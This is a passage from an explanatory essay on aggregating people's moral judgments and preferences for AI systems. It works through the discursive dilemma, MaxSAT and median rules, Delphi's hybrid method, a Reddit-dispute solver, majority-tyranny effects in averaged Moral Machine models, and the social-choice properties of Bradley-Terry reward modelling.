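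- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of answers, provided each contributor answers every question, avoids contradiction and accepts whatever follows from their answers.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if contributors swap their sets of answers.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to a question depends only on the contributors' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
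- **Collective rationality.** The group also answers every question, avoids contradiction and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

The example of Anna, Ben and Clara proves this for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of people who support a statement can matter. "Blameworthy" has one supporter and "not blameworthy" has two, and a rational group must accept exactly one of the two. If the group accepts statements with two supporters, it accepts harm, intent and "not blameworthy", which contradict each other. If it accepts statements with one supporter and rejects those with two, it accepts "blameworthy" but rejects harm and intent, which blame requires.

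Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction, but only by leaving all three questions unanswered. Giving up anonymity is no better, because the only rules that still meet the other three conditions always make one person's answers the group's, according to a later result that List reviews.

Giving up universal domain is more promising. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of contributors can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. The group's answers are then those of the person in the middle. Such a lineup might exist if contributors differed only in how strict they were. There is none in the example. The questions about harm and intent put Anna between Ben and Clara, but she alone finds the act blameworthy, so the people who disagree with her on that question stand on both sides of her. A project can check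 whether its contributors line up this way, but it cannot make them line up.

### Deciding the premises or the conclusion

The remaining option is to give up systematicity and treat some questions differently from others. Under the premise-based rule, contributors vote on harm and intent, and the verdict on blame is derived from the results. In the example, the verdict is that the act is blameworthy, although two of the three contributors disagree. Under the conclusion-based rule, they vote only on blame, and the verdict is that the act is not blameworthy.

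The premise-based verdict comes with reasons, which helps if a system has to explain its verdicts. But List and Pettit point out that the contributors must first agree which statements are the premises. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their views. Ben thinks that the act did harm but is not blameworthy. If he falsely answers that it did no harm, there is no longer a majority for harm, and he gets the verdict he wants.

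The conclusion-based verdict matches what most contributors think of the act, but the group has no reason to give for it. It cannot say that the act did no harm, or that the person meant none, because most contributors reject each of these claims.

Voting on the premises makes more sense if contributors are good judges of the facts and the rule linking the premises to the conclusion is secure, while voting on the conclusion makes more sense if they considered something the listed premises omit, such as provocation.

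### Solving the case as MaxSAT

A third approach considers all the questions together and chooses the consistent set of answers that contradicts the fewest votes. In the literature this is called the median rule or the distance-based rule. It is an example of maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, in which a program called a solver decides which statements to make true and which false. Soft constraints may be violated at a stated cost, while hard constraints may not be violated. The solver minimises

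total cost = Σₖ wₖvₖ

where wₖ is the weight of soft constraint k, and vₖ is 1 if the chosen answers violate it and 0 if they don't.

In the example, the nine votes are soft constraints and the rule about blame is a hard one. Four sets of answers obey the rule:

| Harm, intent, blame | Votes violated (Anna, Ben, Clara) | Cost with equal weights | Cost if votes on harm and intent count double | Cost if votes on blame count double |
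|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Yes, no, no | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| No, yes, no | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| No, no, no | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The majority's own answers would violate only three votes, but they break the hard constraint. With equal weights, three sets of answers tie at four violated votes, and each is one contributor's complete view. The weights therefore decide the outcome. The act is blameworthy if votes on harm and intent count double, as under the premise-based rule. If votes on blame count double instead, it is not blameworthy, but the solver cannot determine whether harm or intent was missing. Weighting one contributor slightly more also breaks the tie. If each of Ben's votes has a weight of 1.1, his set of answers wins because the votes it violates have a total weight of 4, compared with 4.2 for each of the other two sets.

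Logical constraints make the result consistent, but they do not determine the weights or the linking rule. A court takes its rule for liability from the law, whereas in a moral survey the researchers choose the rule, and some contributors may reject it. Someone who thinks that careless harm is also blameworthy might answer yes, no, yes. This view is not irrational, but every set of answers that the hard constraint allows contradicts at least one of that person's votes.

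Researchers could make the linking rule a soft constraint instead. In the example, the majority's contradictory answers would then have a total penalty of 3 plus the rule's weight. The solver would return those answers whenever the rule's weight was below 1.

Checking every combination of answers is easy for three yes-or-no questions but soon becomes impractical, since 30 questions have over a billion combinations. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, says the task takes a lot of computation, but notes that researchers have found ways to optimise other computationally demanding logical problems.

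### Delphi's hybrid version

Researchers can also use logical constraints to correct a model that has learned from crowd-sourced judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tried this with Delphi, because it sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make, for example on "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Their hybrid version compares Delphi's judgment of a situation with its judgments of related ones. For "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

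1. A language model rewrites the description, for example as "defending your child by shooting a bear". A parser also splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the description, the paraphrases and the parts as positive, neutral or negative.
3. Handwritten rules add further judgments. They apply ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". To see which principles are relevant, another model lists likely motives and consequences, and the program counts morally significant words among them.
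4. Each judgment becomes a node in a graph. An edge connects two nodes if their judgments conflict, for example because they are about the same moral concept but differ, or because one judgment entails something that the other denies.
5. An optimiser chooses which judgments to keep, and a majority vote among those gives the final answer.

In the fifth step, the optimiser maximises

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

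Here xᵢ is 1 if the optimiser keeps judgment i and 0 if it rejects it. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ is 0 if the optimiser keeps both judgments and 1 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's judgments of the original description and its paraphrases, and 1 for Delphi's judgments of the parts and for the rules. Jiang and colleagues chose these weights because they worked well on development data.

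Conflicts are soft constraints, and with these weights the optimiser may keep judgments that contradict each other. Keeping both sides of a conflict loses only one point, while rejecting a judgment of the original description loses three. The optimiser is therefore sure to reject such a judgment only if that judgment conflicts with more than three of the others it keeps. If two paraphrases conflict only with each other, keeping both scores 6 and rejecting one scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the optimiser keeps both. The final majority vote has to settle the conflicts that remain.

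The method can still outvote a bad judgment. Delphi judged "mass genocide for greater good" to be neutral, but it gave negative judgments of two paraphrases and of "mass genocide" on its own. The rules and the hybrid version also gave negative judgments.

Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on difficult, strongly moral questions that people had put to Delphi's public demonstration. Accuracy rose by 3.7% compared with Delphi alone, but fell by 2.0% on a sample of the ordinary judgments used to test Delphi. The loss is more than half the size of the gain, though they call the loss "minimal" and the gain "relatively sizeable". If both figures are percentage points and carry over to everyday use, the hybrid is more accurate overall only if at least about a third of questions are of the difficult kind.

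Part of the gain could also come from the choice of questions, because the researchers picked topics that Delphi found challenging, which left more mistakes for any alternative to correct. They took the majority verdict of five people as the correct answer, so higher accuracy means a closer match to majority opinion.

The graph lets users trace where a judgment came from and change a rule, but some of the choices built into it are hard to justify morally. The researchers programmed some of Gert's principles in more than one way, and each version became a separate node. In the genocide example, "do not kill" appears twice. A principle can gain influence because a programmer wrote two versions of it. The hybrid reconciles one trained model's answers with each other and with a set of rules, but it does not reconcile the judgments of the people it was trained on, since their disagreements are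 no longer visible at this stage.

### A solver for Reddit disputes

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, apply MaxSAT more directly to people's judgments. They use the same Reddit forum that Scruples took its stories from, and treat each comment as testimony, weighted by how well its author argues.

A language model, GPT-5.1, reads each comment and extracts four yes-or-no claims about the storyteller: whether they did harm, whether they intended it, whether they showed empathy and whether they apologised. It also scores the comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and lack of bias. These scores give the comment two weights:

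weight on harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × lack of bias

weight on empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × lack of bias

Each weight can range from 2 to 50, so the best comment counts 25 times as much as the worst. The solver then decides which of the four claims to accept, and a table turns them into a verdict:

| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Who is to blame |
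|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | The other person |
| Yes | Yes | Either | The storyteller |
| Yes | No | Yes | No one |
| Yes | No | No | Everyone |

Munir and colleagues' solver decides each of the four claims (harm, intent, empathy and apology) separately, although they say that it "enforces global coherence". According to their appendix, they added no hard constraints, so nothing links the claims and the solver may return any of the 16 combinations. Because the total cost is the sum of the four claims' costs, the solver accepts a claim if the comments that support it have more total weight than those that deny it, which a spreadsheet could also calculate.

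The method therefore uses premise-based voting. It takes four weighted majority votes and looks up the resulting verdict in a table. The paper says that if one expert with a weight of 50 disagrees with ten trolls with a weight of 5 each, the solver will return the expert's judgment. But the two sides tie at 50, and an eleventh troll would outvote the expert.

Premise-based voting can by itself make verdicts stricter. Suppose comments with 60% of the weight say the storyteller did harm, and comments with 60% of the weight say the storyteller intended it. The method accepts both claims, so its verdict is that the storyteller is to blame. But if the two claims are statistically independent, comments that make both have only 36% of the weight. Applying the same table to each comment separately would give 36% of the weight to blaming the storyteller and 40% to blaming the other person, so the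 verdict would be that the other person is to blame. In practice, commenters who see harm are probably more likely to see intent too, which would make the effect smaller.

The solver also doesn't use the verdicts the commenters gave. Munir and colleagues could have made each verdict a fifth soft constraint and the table a hard one. The solver would then have had to resolve a real conflict between people's reasons and their conclusions.

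### Where the stricter verdicts come from

Munir and colleagues' method changed the verdict on 372 of 600 posts (62%), most often from blaming the other person to blaming the storyteller. They conclude that giving more weight to good reasoning reveals a stricter and more principled view than the crowd's.

Munir and colleagues use the forum's official verdict as the "majority" label, but that verdict comes from the single comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes). The 62% is therefore how often the method differs from that comment, not how often it differs from what most commenters said.

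The choice of posts also makes changes more likely. The researchers selected posts on which commenters disagreed strongly, and different aggregation rules will often give different verdicts on such posts. If every commenter blamed either the storyteller or the other person, a post would qualify only if the smaller side had at least about 32% of the comments. Two unrelated rules that each blamed the storyteller half the time and the other person half the time would disagree on 50% of posts. But they would not shift verdicts mostly in one direction, so the greater strictness still needs an explanation.

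Munir and colleagues give two. Storytellers leave out facts that make them look bad, and careful commenters notice the gaps. Early comments also influence later ones, while the method ignores popularity. Both are plausible, but so are several explanations that have nothing to do with better reasoning:

- The table always blames the storyteller alone for intentional harm. If both people hurt each other deliberately, it cannot blame both, because it has no information about the other person's conduct. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.
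- The table is meant to apply to unjustified harm. If the language model also records justified harm, such as the hurt caused by ending a relationship, the table will blame people for acts that commenters defended.
- The language model sometimes confuses who did what. When people checked its reading of 400 comments, they accepted 81%, and 7% contained this kind of mistake. A comment that defends the storyteller because the other person did harm could then count as evidence against the storyteller.
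- The quality scores reflect what GPT-5.1 considers fair and well argued. If it tends to give critical comments higher scores, the verdicts will be stricter.

Two further tests would help distinguish between these explanations. One would give every comment the same weight but keep the table. If this produced the same shift towards blame, the quality scores could not be the cause. The other would keep the weights but apply them to the commenters' own verdicts. The paper reports neither test, but it provides the code and data needed to run them.

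The strongest evidence for the method is a check by three reviewers, whose judgments agreed with the method's verdicts on 86% of 50 posts. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 93%. The reviewers didn't see Reddit's verdict or the claims the solver had accepted, but the paper doesn't specify whether they saw the method's verdict. If they did, they may have accepted verdicts they wouldn't have reached on their own.

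The result is more impressive if the reviewers judged independently. They disagreed with the method on only seven of the 50 posts. If the method had changed 31 of Reddit's 50 verdicts (62%), the reviewers could have agreed with Reddit on at most 26 posts (52%). That would be good evidence that the method matches these reviewers better than the top comment does. But only one reviewer judged each post, and Munir and colleagues describe their reviewers as a small and fairly homogeneous group. Other reviewers might have sided with Reddit more often, and an ordinary vote among all commenters might have matched these reviewers just as well.

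### Egalitarian rules

Minimising the total number of violated votes can leave a few people with a result they reject on every question. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two alternatives. Both use each contributor's distance from the result, meaning the number of their answers it contradicts. The maximin rule minimises the largest distance, while the equity rule minimises the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

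Suppose that only Anna (yes, yes, yes) and Clara (no, yes, no) judge the act. The sets of answers that obey the rule about blame have these distances:

| Harm, intent, blame | Distance from Anna | Distance from Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 2 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 0 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 |

Under the maximin rule, the first three tie. The equity rule selects only the second, because it is equally far from both contributors. This result rejects the one judgment Anna and Clara shared, that the person meant to do harm. (The paper's own example has the same structure but lists different winners, which do not fit its definitions.) Botan and colleagues recognise this kind of risk, noting that a teacher who tries to satisfy all children equally may buy toys that none of them really likes.

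These rules protect minorities because the number of people who give the same answers doesn't affect the result. If another hundred people gave the same answers as Anna, the result wouldn't change. For the same reason, one careless contributor could have as much influence as a hundred attentive ones. Botan and colleagues also prove that every rule with either property is open to strategic voting, so contributors can sometimes do better by misreporting their views.

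### Arguments between stakeholders

Another approach compares arguments instead of counting votes. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), each stakeholder in an automated system supplies rules and the values behind them. The program builds arguments from the rules, records which arguments attack which, and looks for sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that together answer every attack from outside the set.

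The main example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. One argument, based on the law, is that the home should alert the police. The parents argue that it should tell them but not the police, and the manufacturer argues that it should protect its customers' privacy. The teenager argues that medical use would not count as illegal, but an observation that the use is recreational defeats this argument.

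There are now two sets of mutually compatible arguments, one containing the law's argument and the other containing the parents' and the manufacturer's. To choose between them, the program uses a ranking of values that puts legality first and health last. The paper gives two ways to compare sets of values. Under one, the home should call the police, and under the other, the two sets tie.

The arguments show exactly where the stakeholders disagree, and the program can use them to explain its decision. But Liao and colleagues assume someone has already supplied the ranking. If the stakeholders rank legality, privacy and autonomy differently, they still have to settle their disagreement about the ranking.

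If the use were medical, the teenager's argument would defeat the law's. That one fact would remove the conflict, and the arguments against calling the police would stand without any need to rank values.

### Apparent contradictions

Many crowd-sourced judgments contradict each other only because contributors assumed different facts. For example, a story may not say whether the salesperson ignored a "no callers" sign. Two contributors' full views may then be "wrong if there was no sign" and "acceptable if there was a sign", which can both be true. A solver that receives only the verdicts has to violate one of them unnecessarily.

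If the two contributors still disagree once they know the missing fact, their conflict is more likely to be real. Assuming that a missing fact explains the disagreement is not enough, because one can make any set of judgments look consistent by inventing a different assumption for each contributor.

General judgments can also seem to contradict more specific ones. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. These judgments conflict only if the first means that killing a bear is always wrong. Most people would take it to mean that it is wrong unless there is a good reason. A system that treats every general judgment as a rule without exceptions will find contradictions where there are none, and may reject a sensible judgment to remove them.

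In one Reddit dispute that Munir and colleagues describe, the storyteller called someone a creep and slammed the door. Many commenters excused this because the storyteller's sister had been intrusive. Others pointed out that, according to the post, the person at the door was autistic. The method gave these critics more weight and found the storyteller at fault. Some of the commenters who excused the storyteller may have missed the detail about autism, while others may have noticed it and still found the reaction excusable. Weighting the comments does not distinguish between these two groups, but pointing out the detail and asking the commenters again would.

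Facts that the storyteller left out are harder to deal with. Munir and colleagues value comments that spot gaps or suggest another interpretation, but a guess about what really happened is weaker evidence than something in the post. Two careful commenters may also fill the same gap differently. Munir and colleagues accept that the solver cannot recover missing context.

Some contradictions remain even when everyone has the same facts. Two people may agree that an act did harm and that the person was careless but meant no harm, yet disagree about blame because only one of them thinks blame requires intent. More detail about the case would not resolve this, and a solver can resolve it only by adopting a linking rule that one of them rejects. A project can discover such disagreements by asking contributors about the rule as well as the case.

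## What happens when many people's preferences are averaged into one model?

The rules described so far settle cases that contributors have already judged. A driverless car would meet cases that nobody has judged, so a project may instead model each person's preferences and combine the models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, set out four steps:

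1. Ask people to compare pairs of options.
2. Fit a model to each person's choices that can score any option.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When a new dilemma arises, use the combined model to choose an option.

They applied these steps to 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. In their plan, the car would take the fourth step only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do.

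Each model is linear, so person n's score for an outcome with features x is the weighted sum wₙ · x. The model is a close relative of Bradley-Terry, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one:

P(a chosen over b) = Φ(wₙ · a − wₙ · b)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 84% and a gap of 2 means 98%. The combined model uses the average of everyone's weights:

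w̄ = (w₁ + … + w_N)/N

The car would score each available outcome with w̄ and choose the highest.

### Speed and the choice of voting rule

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a car can act on society's combined opinion even though ethicists have not agreed on principles. Their method is also fast, because the averaged model needs only ten scores to choose among ten possible outcomes. An ordinary vote would require knowing how many people hold each of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

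They also prove that, under their model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. If people's rankings follow the averaged model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. Most familiar rules, including plurality voting, meet these conditions. The result holds because a ranking that places the higher-scoring of two options first is always at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped.

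However, this guarantee applies to the electorate that the averaged model describes, whose views scatter around a single centre. If the real contributors fall into groups with different views, the averaged model can choose an option that would lose under all these rules if the contributors themselves voted.

Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently. Suppose one person picks option a 98% of the time and another picks option b 84% of the time. The score gaps are 2 in favour of a and 1 in favour of b, so the average favours a. This is a reasonable compromise if the gaps show how much each person cares, but they may only show how consistently each person answers. Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar objection to a parallel project on kidney exchange. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that saving the young patient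 is worth nine times as much.

### When individual errors cancel out

Another argument for combining people's views is that the moral mistakes peculiar to each person may cancel out. In *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, Zhang and Conitzer (2019) work out when this would happen. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a theory of how many examples a learner needs. Their method learns a single rule from people's judgments on examples instead of averaging weights.

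They illustrate the problem with three people who each judge three cases. The cases have three abstract features, which one could read as harm, intent and a failure to apologise:

| | Harm only | Harm, no apology | Harm and intent | No apology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Bob | Acceptable | Wrong | – | Acceptable |
| Charlie | Acceptable | – | Wrong | Acceptable |

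Each possible rule lists features that must all be present for an act to be wrong. Alice's answers fit the rule "harm", and Bob's fit "harm and no apology". Charlie's fit either "intent" or "harm and intent". Alice's rule contradicts two of the nine judgments, the fewest of any possible rule. But if the project first takes a majority vote on each kind of case, these four rules tie, each contradicting one majority verdict.

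Zhang and Conitzer compare such methods by assuming that one correct rule exists and that each person follows a randomly distorted version of it. If the distorted versions are on average closer to the correct rule than to any other, the rule that contradicts the fewest judgments is very probably correct, given enough judgments. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, and one judgment per person is sufficient if enough people take part.

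The Moral Machine data contain about 14 choices per person, too few to determine one person's weights for 20 kinds of character. If everyone shares one rule, however, the choices of over a million people could be enough to determine it, which supports using the data. Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether moral questions have correct answers and suggest that sceptics treat the assumption that they do as "a useful fiction". The assumption is no longer useful if people follow different rules. If 60% of contributors follow one rule and 40% another, the rule that contradicts the fewest judgments is the larger group's, and recruiting more people doesn't change that.

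### Two groups with different priorities

Averaging weights allows more compromise, but the smaller group still gets less than its share. Suppose that 60% of contributors care only about how many people survive, and 40% care only about whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. If each person's weight vector has length 1, so that nobody gains influence by answering more predictably, the majority's vectors are (1, 0), the minority's are (0, 1), and the average is (0.6, 0.4).

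A person prefers a to b if w · (a − b) is positive, so the answer depends only on the direction of the difference between the options. If these differences point evenly in all directions, two people whose vectors are φ degrees apart disagree on φ/180 of all comparisons. The two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, so they disagree on half. The average vector is 33.7 degrees from the majority's and 56.3 from the minority's. It therefore sides with the minority in 33.7/90, or 37%, of the disputed cases. The same calculation for other angles gives:

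| Angle between the groups' vectors | Comparisons they dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A group that makes up 40% of contributors always wins less than 40% of disputed cases, and its share shrinks as the two groups' preferences diverge. If their preferences are exact opposites, the minority's weights cancel only part of the majority's, so the average still favors the majority and the minority never wins.

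In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) found this pattern for minorities of every size. They analysed a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and comparisons that point evenly in all directions. Real groups are less uniform, but Feffer and colleagues argue that this variation would not simply make the problem disappear.

The result also depends on the assumption about the comparisons. If the options in most disputed cases differed greatly in the number of survivors but only slightly in legality, the majority in the example would win nearly all of them.

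### Strategic reporting

These figures apply when everyone answers honestly, but both groups can gain by misreporting. In the 90-degree example, the minority could exaggerate by reporting (−0.67, 0.75), as if it also wanted fewer people to survive. If the majority stays honest, this raises the minority's share of disputed cases from 37% to 46%.

The majority has a stronger response. If the minority reports its true vector, (0, 1), the majority can report (0.75, −0.67), as if it favoured people who cross illegally. The average is then

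0.6 × (0.75, −0.67) + 0.4 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.45, 0)

which has the same direction as the majority's true vector, so the majority wins every disputed case.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. If the groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing only its own report, the majority therefore wins every disputed case. For a minority with share α of the population, an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the true vectors is less than

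180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α))

For a minority of 40%, the limit is about 138 degrees. If the groups' vectors are 150 degrees apart, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

How much it matters if people lie about their preferences depends on who takes part. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate their lies if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. But one visitor among 1.3 million has almost no effect on the average, and so has almost nothing to gain by lying. The risk is greater with an organised campaign, or with a small panel of stakeholders who know how the project will use their answers.

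Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average, one of which is the median of each weight. Individuals cannot manipulate the median to their advantage. But if there are two groups and the members of each share the same preferences, the median equals the majority's weights, so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone reports their preferences honestly.

The other method, random dictatorship, draws one contributor at random and follows that person's preferences. A 40% minority then wins 40% of disputed cases on average, whatever the angle between its preferences and the majority's, and nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Critics object that this leaves major decisions to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. People may also be less willing to accept a stranger's preferences than a colleague's. Feffer and colleagues do not think a better formula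 alone will solve the problem, and they want people with conflicting values to have ways to debate those values.

### Pooled training and the Borda count

Many projects fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons instead of fitting a separate model to each person's. Developers of language models often do this to train a reward model, which scores possible responses. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this method implicitly applies a voting rule called Borda count. If the model can give every option its own score and has enough data, it ranks options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the probability that a random contributor prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

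At the best fit, no small change to an option's score can improve the model's predictions, so the option's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

Suppose five contributors rank three ways of responding to a colleague who has padded an expense claim. Three rank reporting it first, talking to the colleague second, and ignoring it last. The other two rank talking to the colleague first, ignoring it second, and reporting it last.

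| Option | Wins against "report" | Wins against "talk" | Wins against "ignore" | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Talk | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Ignore | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers reporting to each alternative, but the model ranks talking first. It predicts that people prefer talking to reporting 58% of the time, although only 40% of the contributors do.

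This result can be defended because none of the five contributors ranks talking last, while two rank reporting last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. They also report the classic criticism that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

The ranking also depends on which options the researchers include, which is harder to defend. Without "ignore", the model would rank reporting first. It would also rank reporting first if the researchers added three reworded versions of "talk" and contributors were indifferent between all four versions. Each version would then win 58% of its comparisons on average, while reporting would still win 60%. Neither change alters anyone's moral views, so the reversal is an artefact of the option list.

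According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers can limit this effect by giving less weight to options that closely resemble others. To do this, someone has to decide how to measure resemblance.

A project can also change the voting rule unintentionally. If it replaces the five answers to each comparison with the majority's answer before training, the model follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Reporting then comes first because it wins both of its contests.

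### Overriding a unanimous preference

The Borda result requires a separate score for every option. A model that scores new options must calculate the scores from features, and it may then contradict a preference that everyone shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this for linear models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or many similar losses in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They also showed that such models can contradict majority preferences even when those preferences form a consistent ranking.

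*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a case that needs only one contributor. In this version, options have two features, benefit and fairness, and the contributor gives fairness twice as much weight as benefit. The model's weight vector must have length 1.

| Option | Benefit | Fairness | Contributor's score (weights 0.5 and 1) | Model's score (weights 1.00 and 0.06) |
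|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The contributor prefers C to B, but the best-fitting model ranks B above C. Option A differs greatly from the others in benefit, so the model reduces its loss most by putting nearly all its weight on benefit. It predicts the two comparisons with A confidently and gets the close comparison between B and C wrong.

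Without a limit on the size of its weights, a model trained on a single contributor's answers could copy that person's priorities and scale up the weights until it predicted every answer confidently. When contributors disagree, no one has to impose a limit, because large weights produce confident predictions that some contributors contradict.

A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial models of any fixed degree and some small neural networks can still fail to preserve a preference that every contributor shares. Better data can help. If comparisons cover all directions evenly and the options in each pair are equally far apart, a linear model preserves every unanimous preference, provided that at least two contributors have different priorities. If the distances vary, the model can fail to do so even when the comparisons cover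 all directions evenly.

In these ideal conditions, pooled Bradley-Terry training produces weights that point in the same direction as the average of the contributors' equal-length vectors. This is because, if everyone answers consistently, each person's answers move the weights along that person's own vector equally strongly. The minority's shares in the two-group example therefore apply here too.

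The model can still contradict a majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If two groups disagree, a model that always followed the majority would switch completely from the first group's priorities to the second's when the second group grew from 49% to 51%. In many applications, people may prefer a result between the two.

### The cost of enforcing the conditions

Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule that preserves unanimous preferences, and majority preferences too if they are consistent. It fills each position in the ranking, from the top down, with the remaining option that wins the most majority contests, skipping any option that no linear model could place there without violating a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear model could reproduce each contributor's own ranking.

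Without that assumption, the conditions may be impossible to meet. If three options have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no linear model can rank the middle one first, even if everyone prefers it. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, therefore measure how far a linear model falls short. They add a correction to each option's score:

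score of option c = w · x_c + ε_c

They then look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and the majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of those preferences to break it. The total correction measures how much a linear model must be adjusted to meet these conditions.

The corrections belong to particular options, so they are no help with new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises comparisons the linear part gets wrong by itself. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four machine-written statements on a topic. Using only the linear part of each model, they compared it with ordinary Bradley-Terry training:

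| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Corrections plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The difference is large, but the researchers measured these error rates on the same rankings they used for fitting. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, a linear model has a lot of freedom to fit them. The results show that Bradley-Terry training violated many preferences that another linear model could have satisfied, but not that the new method would do better on unseen statements.

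### Measuring who gains and who loses

A count of reversed preferences treats a trivial reversal like a serious one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead estimate how much each person gains or loses from a model's decisions compared with tossing a coin. They summarise the decisions in one vector, the model's impact:

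ψ = average over cases of (a − b) × (P(a) − ½)

Here a and b are the feature lists of the two options in a case, and P(a) is the probability that the model chooses a. Suppose a model gives a kidney to patient a with 90% probability. Patient a would gain ten more years of life than patient b but has waited two years less. This case contributes 0.4 × (10, −2), or (4, −0.8).

Person n's gain is wₙ · ψ. If the average over all cases were also (4, −0.8), a person with weights of 1 for years gained and 2 for years waited would have a gain of 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. A person with weights of 1 and 6 would have a gain of 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so the model would be worse than a coin toss for that person.

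Total welfare is the sum of these gains. A system maximises it by always choosing the option that scores higher on the averaged weights, the rule Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. But this rule may leave some people worse off than a coin toss would, and it still gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a family of rules called voting by issues removes the incentive to misreport preferences. The rules use only which option each person prefers in each case, and extra support never makes an option less likely to win. Exaggerating the strength of a preference therefore has no effect, and switching sides can only hurt the person who does it.

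A voting rule can be strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by lying about their preferences, without protecting minorities. Under an ordinary majority vote, for example, a minority that made up 40% of voters on every case would win no disputes. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof, but it chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it.

A project can use random dictatorship without storing a separate model of every person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model that answers partly at random can reproduce the method's average effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as one likes. But random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. If 99 people would each gain 1 from an option and one person would lose 1,000, random dictatorship chooses that option 99% of the time. Averaging the weights would reject it, if the weights captured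 the size of the loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of achievable welfare lost in such cases has no useful upper limit.

They also find that pooled Bradley-Terry training is unexpectedly similar to random dictatorship, which draws a random contributor for each case and copies that person's answer. If the training cases resemble the later ones, the two methods have the same effect, but only if the model chooses at random according to its predicted probabilities. In the example of two opposed groups, such a model would sometimes side with the minority, but a system that always picked the higher-scoring option never would.

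### Limits on harm

A designer can also set a minimum gain for each person or group and maximise total welfare subject to those limits. With a minimum of zero, nobody does worse than with a coin toss. The solution works like averaging with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the same method to groups by using each group's average preferences, although a member could still do badly when the group's average meets the minimum.

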